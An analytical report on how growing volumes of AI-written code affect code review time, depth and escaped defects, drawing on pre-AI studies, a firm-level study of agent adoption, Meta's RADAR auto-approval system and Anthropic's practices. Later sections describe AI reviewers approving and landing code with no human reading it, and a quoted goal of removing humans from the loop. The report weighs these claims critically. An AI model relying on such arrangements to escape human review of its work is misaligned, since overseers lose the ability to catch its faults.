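# Developer review time as AI-generated code grows: what the data show

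## What code review is and how it is measured

Code review is the practice of having someone other than the author read a change to a program before it is added to the team's shared code. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) traces the practice to 1976, when Fagan formalized the "code inspection", in which the author and inspectors examined the code together in one room. Inspections found defects but were cumbersome, and most organizations moved to a lighter process. The author now posts the change in a web tool, and a colleague comments on it when they have time and then approves it.

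Code review works only if people write code slowly enough for others to read it. Developers now submit far more code than they did before AI tools spread, and *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) describes an industry producing code faster than the available reviewers can judge it. To see how reviewers are coping, researchers measure how long approval takes, how closely reviewers look at the code, and how many faults they miss, though none of these has a single agreed metric.

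### From first commit to merge

On GitHub, a site where many teams store their code, a proposed change is called a pull request (PR). Meta's engineers call it a diff. Suppose a developer saves the first piece of work, called a commit, at 9:00 on Monday and opens a PR at 15:00. One minute later an automated checker posts a comment. Nothing more happens until 15:00 on Wednesday, when a colleague reads the PR for ten minutes and asks for a correction. The author uploads a new version on Thursday morning. The colleague spends five minutes on it and approves it at 11:00, the author merges it at 11:30, and the new code goes live on Friday at 9:00.

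| Metric | Clock starts | Clock stops | This PR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding lead | First commit | PR opened | 6 h |
| Pickup time | PR opened | First human review | 48 h 10 min |
| Review lead | First human review | Merge or closure | 20 h 20 min |
| Total cycle time | First commit | Merge or closure | 74 h 30 min |
| Approval latency | PR opened | Approval (in some studies, merge) | 68 h |
| Change lead time | Commit | Code running in production | 96 h |
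| Reviewing effort | Counts only time spent reading and commenting | | 15 min |

The first four rows follow *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of one mid-sized software company. The study ignores bots when timing human review. Otherwise, the checker's comment in the example would count as the first review, pickup time would fall to one minute, and the two-day wait would move into review lead, where it would look like slow reading. Bots accounted for about 38% of all review records at that company.

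GitHub's *Add review cycles and time to adoption phases in the usage API*, a product announcement from July 2026, defines "minutes to review" as the time from a PR's creation to its first review. The figure is a median, although the field's name begins with "avg". It includes only merged PRs, counted on the day they merge, so a growing backlog of unreviewed PRs can go undetected for a while.

Change lead time comes from DORA, a long-running research program on software delivery. *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) defines it as the time from code commit to successful deployment in production. He et al. treat their total cycle time as the same metric, although it ends at merge or closure. In the example, the two measures differ by almost a day.

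### Elapsed time and reviewing effort

Every row of the table except the last measures elapsed time. So does nearly everything that dashboards label "review time", because telemetry (the records that development tools produce automatically) consists of timestamps for events such as opening, commenting and merging. A change that waits two days for a ten-minute read counts as two days of review time.

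Sadowski and colleagues are unusual in having measured both the time developers spend reviewing and the time a change takes from start to finish. Google's review tool logs every interaction, including opening a tab or viewing a file, so they could group a reviewer's actions on one change into sessions, which ended after more than ten minutes without activity. Over five weeks in late 2016, the median developer spent 2.6 hours a week reviewing. The median change took just under 4 hours. Since the median developer reviewed about 4 changes a week, the work comes to roughly 40 minutes per change. This estimate is crude because it mixes medians from different periods, but it gives a sense of the gap between working time and elapsed time, even at a company known for quick reviews.

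Few other data sets allow even that much. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) point out in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* that reviewers do not record the time they spend, so researchers have to use rules of thumb. If the queue doubles and reviewers respond by skimming, latency may also rise while the effort behind each approval falls. Approval time is therefore weak evidence of how much work or care went into a review.

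### Signs of how closely someone looked

Review tools don't directly record how thorough a review was, so researchers infer it from what the tools do record. The simplest proxy is coverage, the share of changes that at least one human reviewed, but it counts a reflexive approval the same as an hour of careful review.

He and colleagues therefore separate substantive reviews, which include a comment written by a human, from silent approvals. A reviewer who approves silently may have read every line and found nothing wrong, or may have read nothing. At Google before AI tools, most changes had one reviewer and no comments beyond the approval itself, and developers there were happy with the process, so a high share of silent approvals is not necessarily a problem. A sharp rise within one team is a stronger sign of less careful review, though cleaner code or a run of trivial changes could also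 cause it.

Counting comments brings other problems. Larger changes attract more comments. At Google, the average peaked at 12.5 comments, for changes of about 1,250 lines. If AI tools make PRs longer, comment counts can rise while reviewers give each line less attention. Developers in their first year at Google also typically received more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving colleagues, so the count partly reflects who wrote the code. A comment about formatting also counts the same as one about a security hole.

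The number of revision rounds is ambiguous in the same way, since many rounds might mean a demanding reviewer, a poor first draft or a misunderstanding. Definitions of a round also differ. GitHub counts the review submissions that a PR receives before merging. Sadowski and colleagues counted how often a change's author sent back a batch of resolved comments, and found that over 80% of changes had at most one such round.

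McIntosh and colleagues used speed to identify hasty reviews. They called a review hasty if the change was approved at a rate faster than 200 lines per hour, so a 400-line change needed at least two hours. But they counted the time from when the author uploaded the change, so if a reviewer left it for two days and then skimmed it in five minutes, the review didn't count as hasty. The measure therefore misses rushed reviews that were put off, which may well be the majority in an overloaded team.

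### Defects that get past review

An escaped defect, in the sense that matters here, is a fault that passes review and comes to light after the change has merged or shipped. The textbook measure is the defect escape rate:

defect escape rate = defects found after release ÷ all defects found

If a team finds 80 defects before release and 20 afterwards, the share found after release is 20%. ISTQB's *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing* (2018) defines the complementary figure, the defect detection percentage, as the number of defects that one level of testing finds, divided by that number plus the number found later by any means. Here it is 80%.

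Firms can rarely compute the rate for code review. The denominator includes defects caught in review, but these are hard to count. When a reviewer writes "this fails on an empty list" and the author fixes it, usually nobody files a defect report, so the only record is a comment thread. The numerator, the number of escapes, keeps changing. DevelopSense's *DER*, a classroom example taken from an old client document, notes that escapes always stand at zero until release, then accumulate for as long as people use the product. Someone must also decide which bugs count as escapes. O'Reilly's *Avoiding the Dreaded "Test Escape"* includes only those that testers could "reasonably" have detected, which leaves room for argument. Finally, someone has to trace each fault back to the change that introduced it, possibly months earlier.

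The escape rate can mislead because it can fall even when users encounter as many bugs as before. For example, if a team installs an automated reviewer that logs hundreds of trivial defects before release, those defects increase the denominator and lower the rate.

So studies use substitutes:

- **Reverts.** A revert undoes an earlier merged change. Reverts are easy to count, but teams often repair a fault with a new change instead, and sometimes revert for reasons unrelated to defects.
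- **Bug tickets and follow-up fixes.** These catch smaller faults. They depend on people reporting problems and on someone linking the fix to its cause.
- **Incidents.** Outages and other serious failures get investigated, so the records tend to be good. They are also rare, and most defects never cause one.
- **Change failure rate.** Harvey defines it as the percentage of deployments that cause failures in production. One deployment may bundle dozens of PRs. DORA added a companion in 2024, the deployment rework rate: the share of deployments that are unplanned work to fix bugs.

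In *Post Release*, Google test manager Bachman (2007) conceded that there may be no perfect metric for this problem and advised teams to agree on one and track it. This helps a company measure its own changes over time but does little to help compare companies that chose different metrics.

When output is growing, escapes per change can fall while total escapes rise, so the choice between the two measures matters. In another invented example, a team merges 1,000 changes a month and 2% of them carry an escaped defect, which makes 20 escapes. A year later it merges 3,000 changes a month and the share has dropped to 1.5%. Review looks better per change, but users now face 45 faulty changes a month. Similarly, if the revert rate stays flat while volume rises rapidly, the total number of reverted changes also rises rapidly.

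### Review before AI tools

Three older studies supply a baseline. They are history: people wrote nearly all the code in them.

For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers at Microsoft and classified 570 review comments by hand. Finding defects was the top reason for review for 44% of the programmers, but only 14% of the comments concerned defects, mostly small logic errors, while 29% suggested improvements such as more readable code. The sample included only discussion threads with at least two comments, so it would have missed a bug that an author fixed without replying, and the true share of comments about defects may be somewhat higher. Programmers also valued review for spreading knowledge of the code and keeping the team aware of changes. Reviewers found understanding the change hardest, and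 91% said that unfamiliar files took longer to review.

McIntosh and colleagues studied whether review prevents defects in four releases of three open-source projects (Qt, VTK and ITK). They related review habits in each component to the number of defects fixed in the six months after release, controlling for factors such as size and earlier defects. Higher coverage was associated with fewer defects, but it added significant explanatory power in only two of the four releases. In Qt 5.0.0, full review coverage was almost no use for predicting defects, since 87% of the components with post-release defects had it, as did 90% of all components.

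Participation seemed to matter more. Components where many changes merged without discussion had more defects in all three releases that the researchers could test. Their most striking estimate is five additional defects in components where the author alone approved at least 84% of changes, but it comes from one release and from a model that rounds predictions up. It is also a correlation, and neglected parts of a project may have both lax review and more bugs.

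Sadowski and colleagues used logs of 9 million changes from between 2014 and 2016 to describe code review at Google. The median change touched 24 lines. Fewer than a quarter of changes had more than one reviewer, and approval took under 4 hours, compared with roughly 15 to 24 hours in earlier studies of other large projects. They link the speed to small changes, single reviewers and a culture that expects quick answers. When they surveyed 44 developers about a recent change, only 2 said the comments had found a bug.

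### From assistants to agents

The first popular AI coding tools were assistants, which suggest code as a person types and let that person accept or reject each suggestion. Coding agents take an instruction, carry out the whole task and can open the PR themselves. At the company that He and colleagues studied, usage logs begin in February 2025 for Cursor, an AI code editor, and in July 2025 for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Agents built in-house arrived near the end of the study, which ran to April 2026. Someone using an assistant has normally seen the code before a colleague reviews it, but when an agent writes the code, the reviewer may be the first human to read it. Agents also make the data harder to interpret, because the name on a PR no longer shows who or what wrote it. Researchers rely on labels instead, and He and colleagues could not observe how the company attached its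 own "created-by-ai" label.

### Kinds of evidence

Developer surveys capture things that telemetry misses, such as effort, fatigue and whether anyone understood the code, but their results depend on memory and on who chooses to answer.

Correlational studies of telemetry are much larger, often covering millions of PRs. They typically compare heavy users of AI with light users, or AI-written PRs with the rest, but these groups differ to begin with. He and colleagues chose not to compare adopters' output directly with that of non-adopters, because early adopters were already submitting far more PRs before they used the tools.

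Difference-in-differences tries to get around this by comparing changes instead of levels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some firms adopt coding agents and others do not:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters' median approval latency | 20 h | 30 h | +10 h |
| Non-adopters' median approval latency | 24 h | 28 h | +4 h |

Adopters went from 20 hours to 30, while non-adopters went from 24 to 28. The method subtracts the non-adopters' change, a stand-in for whatever was happening to everyone, from the adopters' change. This attributes (30 − 20) − (28 − 24) = 6 extra hours to agents. Looking only at adopters would attribute 10 hours to agents, and comparing the two groups only afterwards would attribute 2.

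The 6 hours measure the effect of adoption only if adopters would otherwise have seen the same 4-hour rise as everyone else. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. Researchers check whether the two groups moved together before adoption, which helps, but the check cannot detect another change that began at the same time, such as a firm relaxing its review rules in the month it brings in agents. When firms adopt at different dates, the comparison group for late adopters can include early adopters whose latency may still be rising, which can bias the estimate. Newer estimators avoid this by using only firms that have not yet adopted as the comparison group.

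Comparing colleagues within one company can underestimate how much coding agents slow review, because adopters and non-adopters share reviewers. If agents add many PRs to the queue, non-adopters' PRs wait longer too.

Randomized experiments assign the tool, or the code under review, at random, so the groups differ at the start only by chance. This makes them the best evidence on cause and effect. But they tend to be small and short, with volunteers working on set tasks, and reviewing one pull request for a study is different from reviewing with forty more waiting.

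## Hundreds of firms that adopted coding agents

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), Harvard economists Chen and Stratton followed several hundred companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times and examined changes in their code, code review and finished products. They conclude that agents increased the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software, and that a bottleneck in code review accounts for the gap.

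The data come from Jellyfish, which sells companies a platform for tracking their engineering teams. The platform combines staff records, calendars, code activity from systems such as GitHub, logs of AI use (for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) and tickets from issue trackers such as Jira, where teams list their tasks. The tickets are especially useful because a resolved ticket means that a whole piece of work has reached production, which a merged PR on GitHub doesn't show.

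Chen and Stratton posted the first version of their working paper in January 2026. Jellyfish publicized a preliminary version that covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. Much larger versions followed on August 4 and November 14. The August estimates for review appear in Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an article labeled as AI-written. The November estimates come secondhand from a blog post, Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026), so they deserve a little less trust.

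### Comparing early and late adopters

The study uses staggered difference-in-differences. Suppose firm A adopts agents in July 2025, firm B adopts them in January 2026 and firm C never does. Only A adopted agents between spring and autumn 2025, so the changes at B and C over that period suggest what would have happened at A without them. By the following spring B has adopted agents too, and C serves as the comparison for B. The estimated effect of adoption is the average of many such comparisons across hundreds of firms.

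The parallel-trends assumption must hold between early adopters and firms that adopted late or never, and Chen and Stratton defend it by citing how companies buy software. A firm gathers information, gets approval from its security and legal teams and runs a small pilot. These steps take far longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that plausibly have little to do with how fast the firm is growing. If two firms decide to buy agents in the same month but legal review takes longer at one, the difference in their adoption dates is close to random.

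This argument is reasonable for firms that adopted agents a few months apart, but less convincing for firms that started looking at agents a year earlier than others, or never looked. A company might want agents because it has just committed to an ambitious release schedule, which would fill the review queue with or without AI. The problem probably gets worse in the later 2026 data, because fewer firms remain without agents and those that do are likely to be unusual.

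Comparing whole firms suits a study of review because it captures the delays that adopters' extra PRs cause for colleagues who don't use agents. But it also groups firms that use the tools heavily with firms that hardly use them. In an earlier post for Jellyfish, Chen and Stratton dated a firm's adoption from the day it began using a business license for GitHub Copilot or Cursor. A company with ten licenses and 500 engineers would count as an adopter under a definition like that. Chen and Stratton think measuring adoption by firm is probably why their estimates of the gain in coding are lower than most.

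### More code, and perhaps more software

Assistants made little difference to the amount of code. In the August version, firms that adopted them wrote 12% more lines, made 9% more commits and opened 5% more PRs, but only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines by 30%, commits by 20% and PRs by 23%, all significant. So assistants gave reviewers little extra code to review, and Chen and Stratton describe a review bottleneck only for agents.

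The two later versions give these figures for agents:

| | August 4 version | November 14 version, as Woodruff reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| People | about 700,000 | 720,542 |
| Work events | about 300 million | 445 million |
| Period | January 2021 to March 2026 | January 2021 to August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1% (submission to approval) |
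| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Resolved Jira issues | not significant, at most +12% | +13.7%, borderline |

*Produktivität mit KI* (2026), an episode about the study from the German podcast Software Architektur im Stream, gives the same November counts of firms and developers, so at least the sample size has a second source.

The increases in agent-produced code and review time across the table may reflect a trend over 2026, a change in the sample, or both. Agents improved over those months, and engineers who already had them probably used them more. But the November sample also has 63 fewer firms and more people, and the published summaries don't separate the effect of the five extra months from the effect of the changed sample.

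The most important difference is in the last row. In August, Chen and Stratton found small positive effects on resolved issues and resolved "epics" (whole projects or features), but could not distinguish them from zero. Their estimates ruled out a rise in output of more than 12%. The best estimate in November is 13.7%, just above that limit. Both results can be right because they cover different firms and periods, but the common summary of the August version, that firms wrote more code and finished no more work, no longer looks well supported. If the November figure is right, finished work grew a bit more than a third as fast as PRs did.

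The number of resolved issues would understate the gain if agents led teams to take on larger tasks. Chen and Stratton checked this in the August version by training a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue. The average predicted time did not change, so the count probably does not miss a large increase in output from larger tasks.

### How much slower approval became

Pipeline Mag reports that average review time rose 49% in the August version, but doesn't specify when a review starts and ends. For the November version, Woodruff reports that approval latency, the time from submission to approval, rose 56.1%. PRs waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the "active review" that followed took 58.5% longer.

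These three numbers are slightly inconsistent. If the wait grew by 59.9% and the review by 58.5%, the total should have grown by a percentage between those two. Perhaps Chen and Stratton estimated each figure on a slightly different set of PRs. Even so, both stages clearly took over 50% longer.

"Active review" is almost certainly the time elapsed from the first review to approval. In the previous section's example PR, that was 20 hours for 15 minutes of work. A 58.5% rise could mean that reviewers read for longer, that PRs go back and forth more often, or that each reply takes longer to arrive because everyone has more replies to write.

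Neither Woodruff nor Pipeline Mag gives the number of hours approval took before the increase. A 56% rise would add about 2 hours to a 4-hour approval, which few teams would mind, but about 27 hours to a 48-hour approval. The August figure is also an average, so a few PRs that sat for weeks could have raised it considerably even if the typical PR waited no longer than before.

### More pull requests, worse drafts or stricter rules

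To explain the slowdown, Chen and Stratton build a model of software production in which AI changes both how many drafts engineers produce and how good each draft is. A draft becomes finished software only after review, so either change can slow output.

A simplified example with invented workloads shows the mechanism. Suppose a team's reviewers have 40 hours a week, a first read takes an hour, and a PR that goes back to its author takes one hour more. If 13% of PRs go back, each PR takes 1.13 hours on average and the team can clear about 35 a week. If 25% go back, the average rises to 1.25 hours and the team can clear only 32. If engineers also submit 23% more PRs, or 43 a week instead of 35, the backlog grows by 11 PRs a week unless the firm finds more hours for review or its reviewers read less carefully.

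This example uses the actual return rates from August. According to Pipeline Mag, the share of PRs on which a reviewer requested changes rose 12 percentage points from a base of 13%.

Extra volume alone could explain the full increase in waiting time, even if drafts got no worse. In the simplest textbook queue, the average time an item spends waiting and in service is 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals). If reviewers can handle 10 PRs a day and 5 arrive, that is 0.20 days. With 35.7% more arrivals, the November estimate, it rises to 1 ÷ (10 − 6.785) = 0.31 days, about 55% longer. The near match with Chen and Stratton's 56.1% is a coincidence, because the result depends on how busy the reviewers were at the start, and real reviewers also write code and go to meetings.

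What volume cannot easily explain is why reviewers ask for more. People with a longer queue have every reason to comment less and approve faster. Instead comments per PR rose by 35%, and the share of PRs sent back almost doubled. Nor were the PRs bigger, since Pipeline Mag reports no significant change in their size. Worse drafts are the obvious explanation. They would also help to account for the weak result on finished work. Before adoption, about 870 of every 1,000 PRs got through without a request for changes. With 23% more PRs and a quarter of them sent back, that number rises only to about 920, or 6% more. (Authors presumably fix and merge most of the others later, but the fixing takes time.)

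The 35% rise in comments per PR may overstate the increase in human review. AI review tools wrote 23.3% of review comments in the August data, and Pipeline Mag does not say whether the rise includes them. If it does, and a firm went from no AI comments to that share, its human comments per PR would have risen by only about 4% (1.35 × 0.767 ≈ 1.04). This is close to a worst case, because firms without coding agents were also adopting AI reviewers, and comparing the two groups would cancel out any increase in AI comments they shared.

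The mix of people submitting PRs might also matter, since newcomers tend to attract more comments, as they did at Google. If agents mainly help junior engineers submit more PRs, the average PR would attract more comments even though nobody's own work had got worse. Chen and Stratton cannot settle this by looking at who got the extra requests, because their estimates are averages over whole firms and do not separate PRs written by agents from those written by people.

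Stricter review rules are the remaining possible explanation. Chen and Stratton interviewed a junior engineer whose company required a senior engineer to approve any AI-generated code after AI-generated commits had caused outages. Only one senior engineer could approve changes on the interviewee's project, and that person reviewed the junior engineer's work about once a week. Coding had become quick, the engineer said, "but code review was still the bottleneck." Such a rule lengthens waits from the day it takes effect, and a senior reviewer may well request more changes than a peer would. The rule could therefore produce every pattern in the review data even if the average draft stayed the same.

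The number of firms that introduced such rules is unknown. Woodruff counts 21 interviews in the paper and mentions only this one as describing outages and a new approval rule. There is also some evidence that rules are not the main cause. The share of workers who review code rose 14% after adoption, whereas a rule that reserves approval for senior staff should leave review to fewer people, although juniors could still comment on PRs they may not approve. This company also wrote its rule because AI-generated code had broken things, so in this case the stricter policy was itself a result of worse drafts.

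Pipeline Mag also argues that policy alone doesn't explain the pattern, because a separate data set shows a similar one. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied GitHub developers, more than 500,000 of them by Pipeline Mag's account, and reports that autonomous agents raised commits by 240%, projects by 80% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues also estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that if AI work became 10% cheaper relative to human work, the ratio of AI to human effort would rise by only about 2.5%. People remain necessary even when AI work is very cheap. These results are good evidence that extra code only partly turns into shipped software, but weaker evidence that review in particular is the cause, since testing, design and deciding what to build could all produce the same drop from commits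 to releases.

A combination of more volume and worse drafts fits the figures best, with stricter rules adding an unknown amount at some firms. These causes have different remedies. Extra reviewing hours would clear poor drafts as well as good ones, though at a higher cost, and developers can check an agent's work before they submit it, as Woodruff recommends. Chen and Stratton therefore seem to go too far when they write, as quoted in Pipeline Mag, that if draft quality is the cause, relief "would require improvements in the technology itself." Better agents would still help, and the findings on draft quality will probably go out of date first. The August data stop in March 2026 and the November data in August.

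### Who does the extra reviewing

Woodruff reports that coding labor fell by 22.7% and review labor rose by 43.4%. The share of workers who review rose by only 14%, which suggests that more people review and that each of them reviews more.

The percentages apply to different bases, so they don't show that the hours saved on coding went into review. Take an engineer who codes for 10 hours a week and reviews for 2.6 (the median review time at Google in 2016). After shifts of this size, the engineer codes for 7.7 hours and reviews for 3.7, which leaves more than an hour for something else. The hours would balance only if review had originally taken about half as much time as coding. It is also unclear how Chen and Stratton measured labor. Their sources log events and meetings, not time spent reading code, so they probably assumed how much work each event represents.

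Most of the extra reviewing seems to have come from existing staff. In the August version, Chen and Stratton found no significant effect of agents on employment. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total workforce. The estimate for engineers is much less precise, and the data are consistent with a fall of up to 13.8%.

Hiring may not relieve the bottleneck. Woodruff reports that 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code, and argues that review capacity therefore depends on how many people understand each part of the system. This fits with what Bacchelli and Bird heard at Microsoft about unfamiliar files. But the 82.8% describes current practice and does not prove that firms have no alternative. It also needs a benchmark, because almost everyone on a small team knows the code. Woodruff mentions 17.2% in connection with reviewers picked at random, but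 it is unclear whether this is the rate of familiarity expected by chance or just the remainder from 100%. If it is the former, firms are strongly favoring reviewers who know the code.

AI tools had taken over little of the review work. Nearly 80% of the firms had used an AI review tool by March 2026, but in the August data these tools appeared on only 10.8% of PRs. They wrote 23.3% of all comments, so they must have commented heavily on the PRs where they appeared. In Woodruff's account of the November version, 79.1% of firms used AI review and humans still did most of the reviewing.

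These findings count against the view that overloaded reviewers simply approve code without careful review. Two days before the post on Chen and Stratton, Woodruff published an essay arguing that review at most teams becomes a rubber stamp when output triples, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper. That was fair for the typical firm in this sample, but the results are averages over 655 firms, and review may have become less thorough at some of them. Output at these firms also rose by about a third, so the data provide little evidence about what happens when it triples.

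All the firms in the sample are Jellyfish customers, and Woodruff suspects that companies that pay for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most. If so, they would notice a growing review queue sooner and move people onto it faster, and review may have held up less well elsewhere. But a company might also buy analytics because it has trouble delivering software, which would bias the sample the other way. Either bias could limit how far the results apply to other firms, but it does not undermine the comparison between earlier and later adopters, since both groups are customers.

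### Bug reports after adoption

If reviewers were missing more bugs, bug reports should rise later. In the November version, bug reports per developer did not change significantly after adoption, and the estimate was slightly negative.

Taken at face value, this is a good result for review. Developers submitted about 36% more PRs and generated no more bug reports, so reports per PR must have fallen by roughly a quarter (1 ÷ 1.357 ≈ 0.74). Finished work grew by 13.7%, so reports per unit of finished work fell by about 12%. Users would still run into about as many bugs as before.

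However, a result can fall short of significance even when there is a real increase. Woodruff gives no range of uncertainty, so readers can't tell whether the data rule out a 5% rise in bug reports or only a 30% one. Bugs also take time to surface, and code that agents wrote in the summer of 2026 had barely been in use when the data ended. Reports depend on habit too, and an engineer who can have an agent fix a fault in minutes may never open a ticket for it.

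Woodruff objects that a count of Jira bug reports is very different from a count of production outages, and that the paper has no data on incidents. A ticket can record anything from a misaligned button to a fault that took down the whole service. The company that began requiring senior approval had outages serious enough to change its rules, but each might count as a single bug report in this measure.

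## Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI: what large AI users report about review

The firms in Chen and Stratton's sample opened about a third more pull requests after adopting agents. Meta and Anthropic report much steeper growth in their own code, and both now let some changes through without a human reading them. OpenAI has published less about volume, but it runs an AI reviewer on every PR in its internal repositories. Some of what the three companies disclose is measured, and the rest describes their rules. For example, Anthropic states that people still review critical changes, but that statement doesn't show how many changes count as critical.

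### Meta's growing queue

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that significant lines per human-landed diff rose by 105.9% over one year. (Meta calls merging "landing".) Developers also produced 51% more diffs a month, and agents accounted for over 80% of that increase. If the two figures cover roughly the same diffs, each developer now sends about three times as many lines to review (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1).

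Reviewers did not keep up, and the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell. Some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting. Adams and colleagues don't say where the share started or how far it fell, so the drop could have been from 95% to 93% or from 95% to 60%.

Meta responded by letting software approve the changes that looked safest. Its system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), can land a change with no human review at all. A typical AI-written change goes through these steps:

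1. RADAR checks where the change came from. Many come from RACER, Meta's agent for routine jobs such as deleting dead code, which follows a stored prompt called a runbook for each kind of job. A runbook qualifies only if it caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and people rarely reverted or rejected its diffs.
2. Fixed rules exclude open-source code, code subject to financial-reporting controls and anything that requires additional reviews.
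3. A machine-learning model, the Diff Risk Score, ranks the change by how likely it is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. Changes from runbooks with a strong record pass if they are among the safest 50%. Most other AI sources have to be in the safest 20%.
4. A language model reads the code and looks for safe edits, such as formatting or added tests, and for warning signs, such as a logic error or a security hole. It must place every edit in a safe category with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A single warning sign sends the change to a human.
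5. The change lands after a delay, during which a human can still reject it. Daily caps, which go up to 2,000 diffs for a trusted runbook, keep any one source from flooding the system.

Scripts that make a fully specified mechanical edit can skip steps 3 and 4, because engineers have already vetted the script. Human-written changes have a stricter limit: by default, they must be among the safest 5%. Changes that pass can land immediately and get a human review afterwards. If they also pass a further check, they need no human review. Each part of Meta can adjust the limits, and one has in effect switched off the risk score for bot-written diffs and relies on the language model's assessment.

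### How safe the automatically approved changes were

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720 of them, or 62%. Diffs that RADAR reviewed had one-third the revert rate of other diffs and one-fiftieth the rate of production incidents. Their median review time, including waiting, was 35% lower than for human-reviewed diffs. Adams and colleagues also report a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time from publishing a diff to closing it, but a time can't fall by more than 100%. They probably meant that it was 3.3 times faster, a cut of about 70%, which is how Houck reads the figure.

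Meta picked these changes because they looked unlikely to cause trouble, so their incident rate would have been low even if nobody had reviewed them. In an illustrative example from Adams and colleagues, flagging the 10% of diffs with the highest risk scores catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% contain only 40% of the harmful diffs, so their incident rate is about 7% of the flagged group's, whoever reviews them. The good safety figures therefore don't show whether RADAR reviews as well as people do. To find out, Meta would have to send some eligible diffs to human reviewers at random and compare the results. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign diffs randomly.

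Domain experts examined all the incidents and, according to an awkwardly worded footnote, seem to have concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This is mildly reassuring, though it's hard to judge in hindsight what a reviewer would have noticed.

There is less evidence that Meta could loosen the rules safely. Meta relaxed the risk threshold from the safest 25% of diffs to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues conclude that safety did not suffer. But their revert and incident figures combine all 535,000 diffs from before and after the change, so the average could hide worse results after it. Many of the diffs may also have been recent. At its peak of 25,000 diffs a day, RADAR would process 535,000 in about three weeks, and some faults take longer than that to surface.

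RADAR was meant to free reviewers for riskier changes. The most important omission is that Adams and colleagues don't report whether the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours recovered. They leave the effects on backlogs and defect escape rates to future work. They also don't give the total number of diffs at Meta, so the share that lands without human review is unknown. Of the three outcomes, Meta doesn't report review depth at all. It gives approval time as percentages without hours, and escaped defects as ratios without the underlying rates.

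Adams and colleagues also mention a network analysis of what happens to shared knowledge when people stop reading each other's code, but they don't present it. They call the trade-off favorable for now and warn that this may change as RADAR handles more diffs.

### How much code Anthropic produces

Anthropic's disclosures over 2026 use several measures:

| Published | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
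| March | Code output per engineer, compared with a year earlier | 3 times (+200%) |
| June | Lines merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 compared with 2024 | 8 times |
| June | Share of merged lines that Claude wrote, May 2026 | over 80% |
| October | Code contributed per engineer per day, third quarter of 2026 compared with 2024 | over 45 times |
| October | Share of code that Claude wrote, September 2026 | over 90% |

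The October figures come from the company's prospectus for its stock market listing, as reported in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026). The June figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

Together, the figures imply that output per engineer rose more than fivefold between the second and third quarters. Some of that rise may be real, but the two figures probably measure different things. The June figure counts merged lines, while the prospectus, as Montoro notes, does not define a "contribution". In June Anthropic explained that its leaders' estimates of 90% or more included scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covered only code merged to production. If the prospectus uses the broader count, part of the rise comes from code that may never have needed a reviewer. Merged lines are what matter for review, and the latest clear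 figure for them is 8 times the 2024 level. Anthropic called that figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", but reviewers have to read the extra lines whether or not they are productive.

### How Anthropic reviews it

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) introduced a product that sends a team of AI agents to look for bugs in each PR. Anthropic was already using it on nearly every PR of its own. The share of PRs that got substantive review comments rose from 16% before Anthropic used the product to 54% afterwards.

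This large change is weak evidence about human reviewers, because the tool writes comments itself and the share would have risen even if people had stopped commenting. ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’* takes the 16% to mean comments from humans, which is plausible, but Anthropic's post doesn't specify.

The tool also reports fewer findings per line in large changes. PRs of more than 1,000 lines average 7.5 findings, or fewer than 7.5 per 1,000 lines, while PRs of under 50 lines average 0.5, or more than 10 per 1,000 lines. Large changes may contain more repetitive code, or the agents may miss more in them. Engineers mark less than 1% of findings as incorrect, but they can also ignore findings they disagree with.

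Anthropic's statements about who makes the final decision have shifted. In March the company wrote that the tool would not approve PRs because "that's still a human call". Its product documentation, *Code Review*, likewise treats findings as advice that neither approves nor blocks a PR. In July Cat Wu, who works on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, described a different practice inside the company in an interview, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). She said a designated code owner still reviews all critical changes to the core of a product by hand, but Claude increasingly does the whole review for changes to the "outer layers". Wu said the team was working toward "a world where humans don't need to be in the loop".

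The team had scaled back human review in stages over more than six months. At first, people reviewed everything. When the AI reviewer seemed to catch every issue in certain files, the team stopped requiring a human to read changes to them. After an incident, engineers add the PR that caused it to a test set, and later versions of the AI reviewer must not do worse on that set.

This method's weakness is that people have to find issues before anyone can count how many the AI reviewer missed. Once people stop reading a set of files, new test cases come mainly from incidents, so faults that don't cause an incident may never enter the test set. Wu did not say what share of PRs no human reads. It could be large, since Claude Tag, an agent that works in the company's Slack channels, lands 65% of the product engineering team's PRs, though people may have reviewed some of those.

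Anthropic gives its customers more cautious advice. Its *AI in the PR review loop* tells them to require approval from code owners, give every path in the code an owner and "make sure those owners are people". The difference may be justified, because Anthropic spent months testing its reviewer on its own code and a new customer has not done the same.

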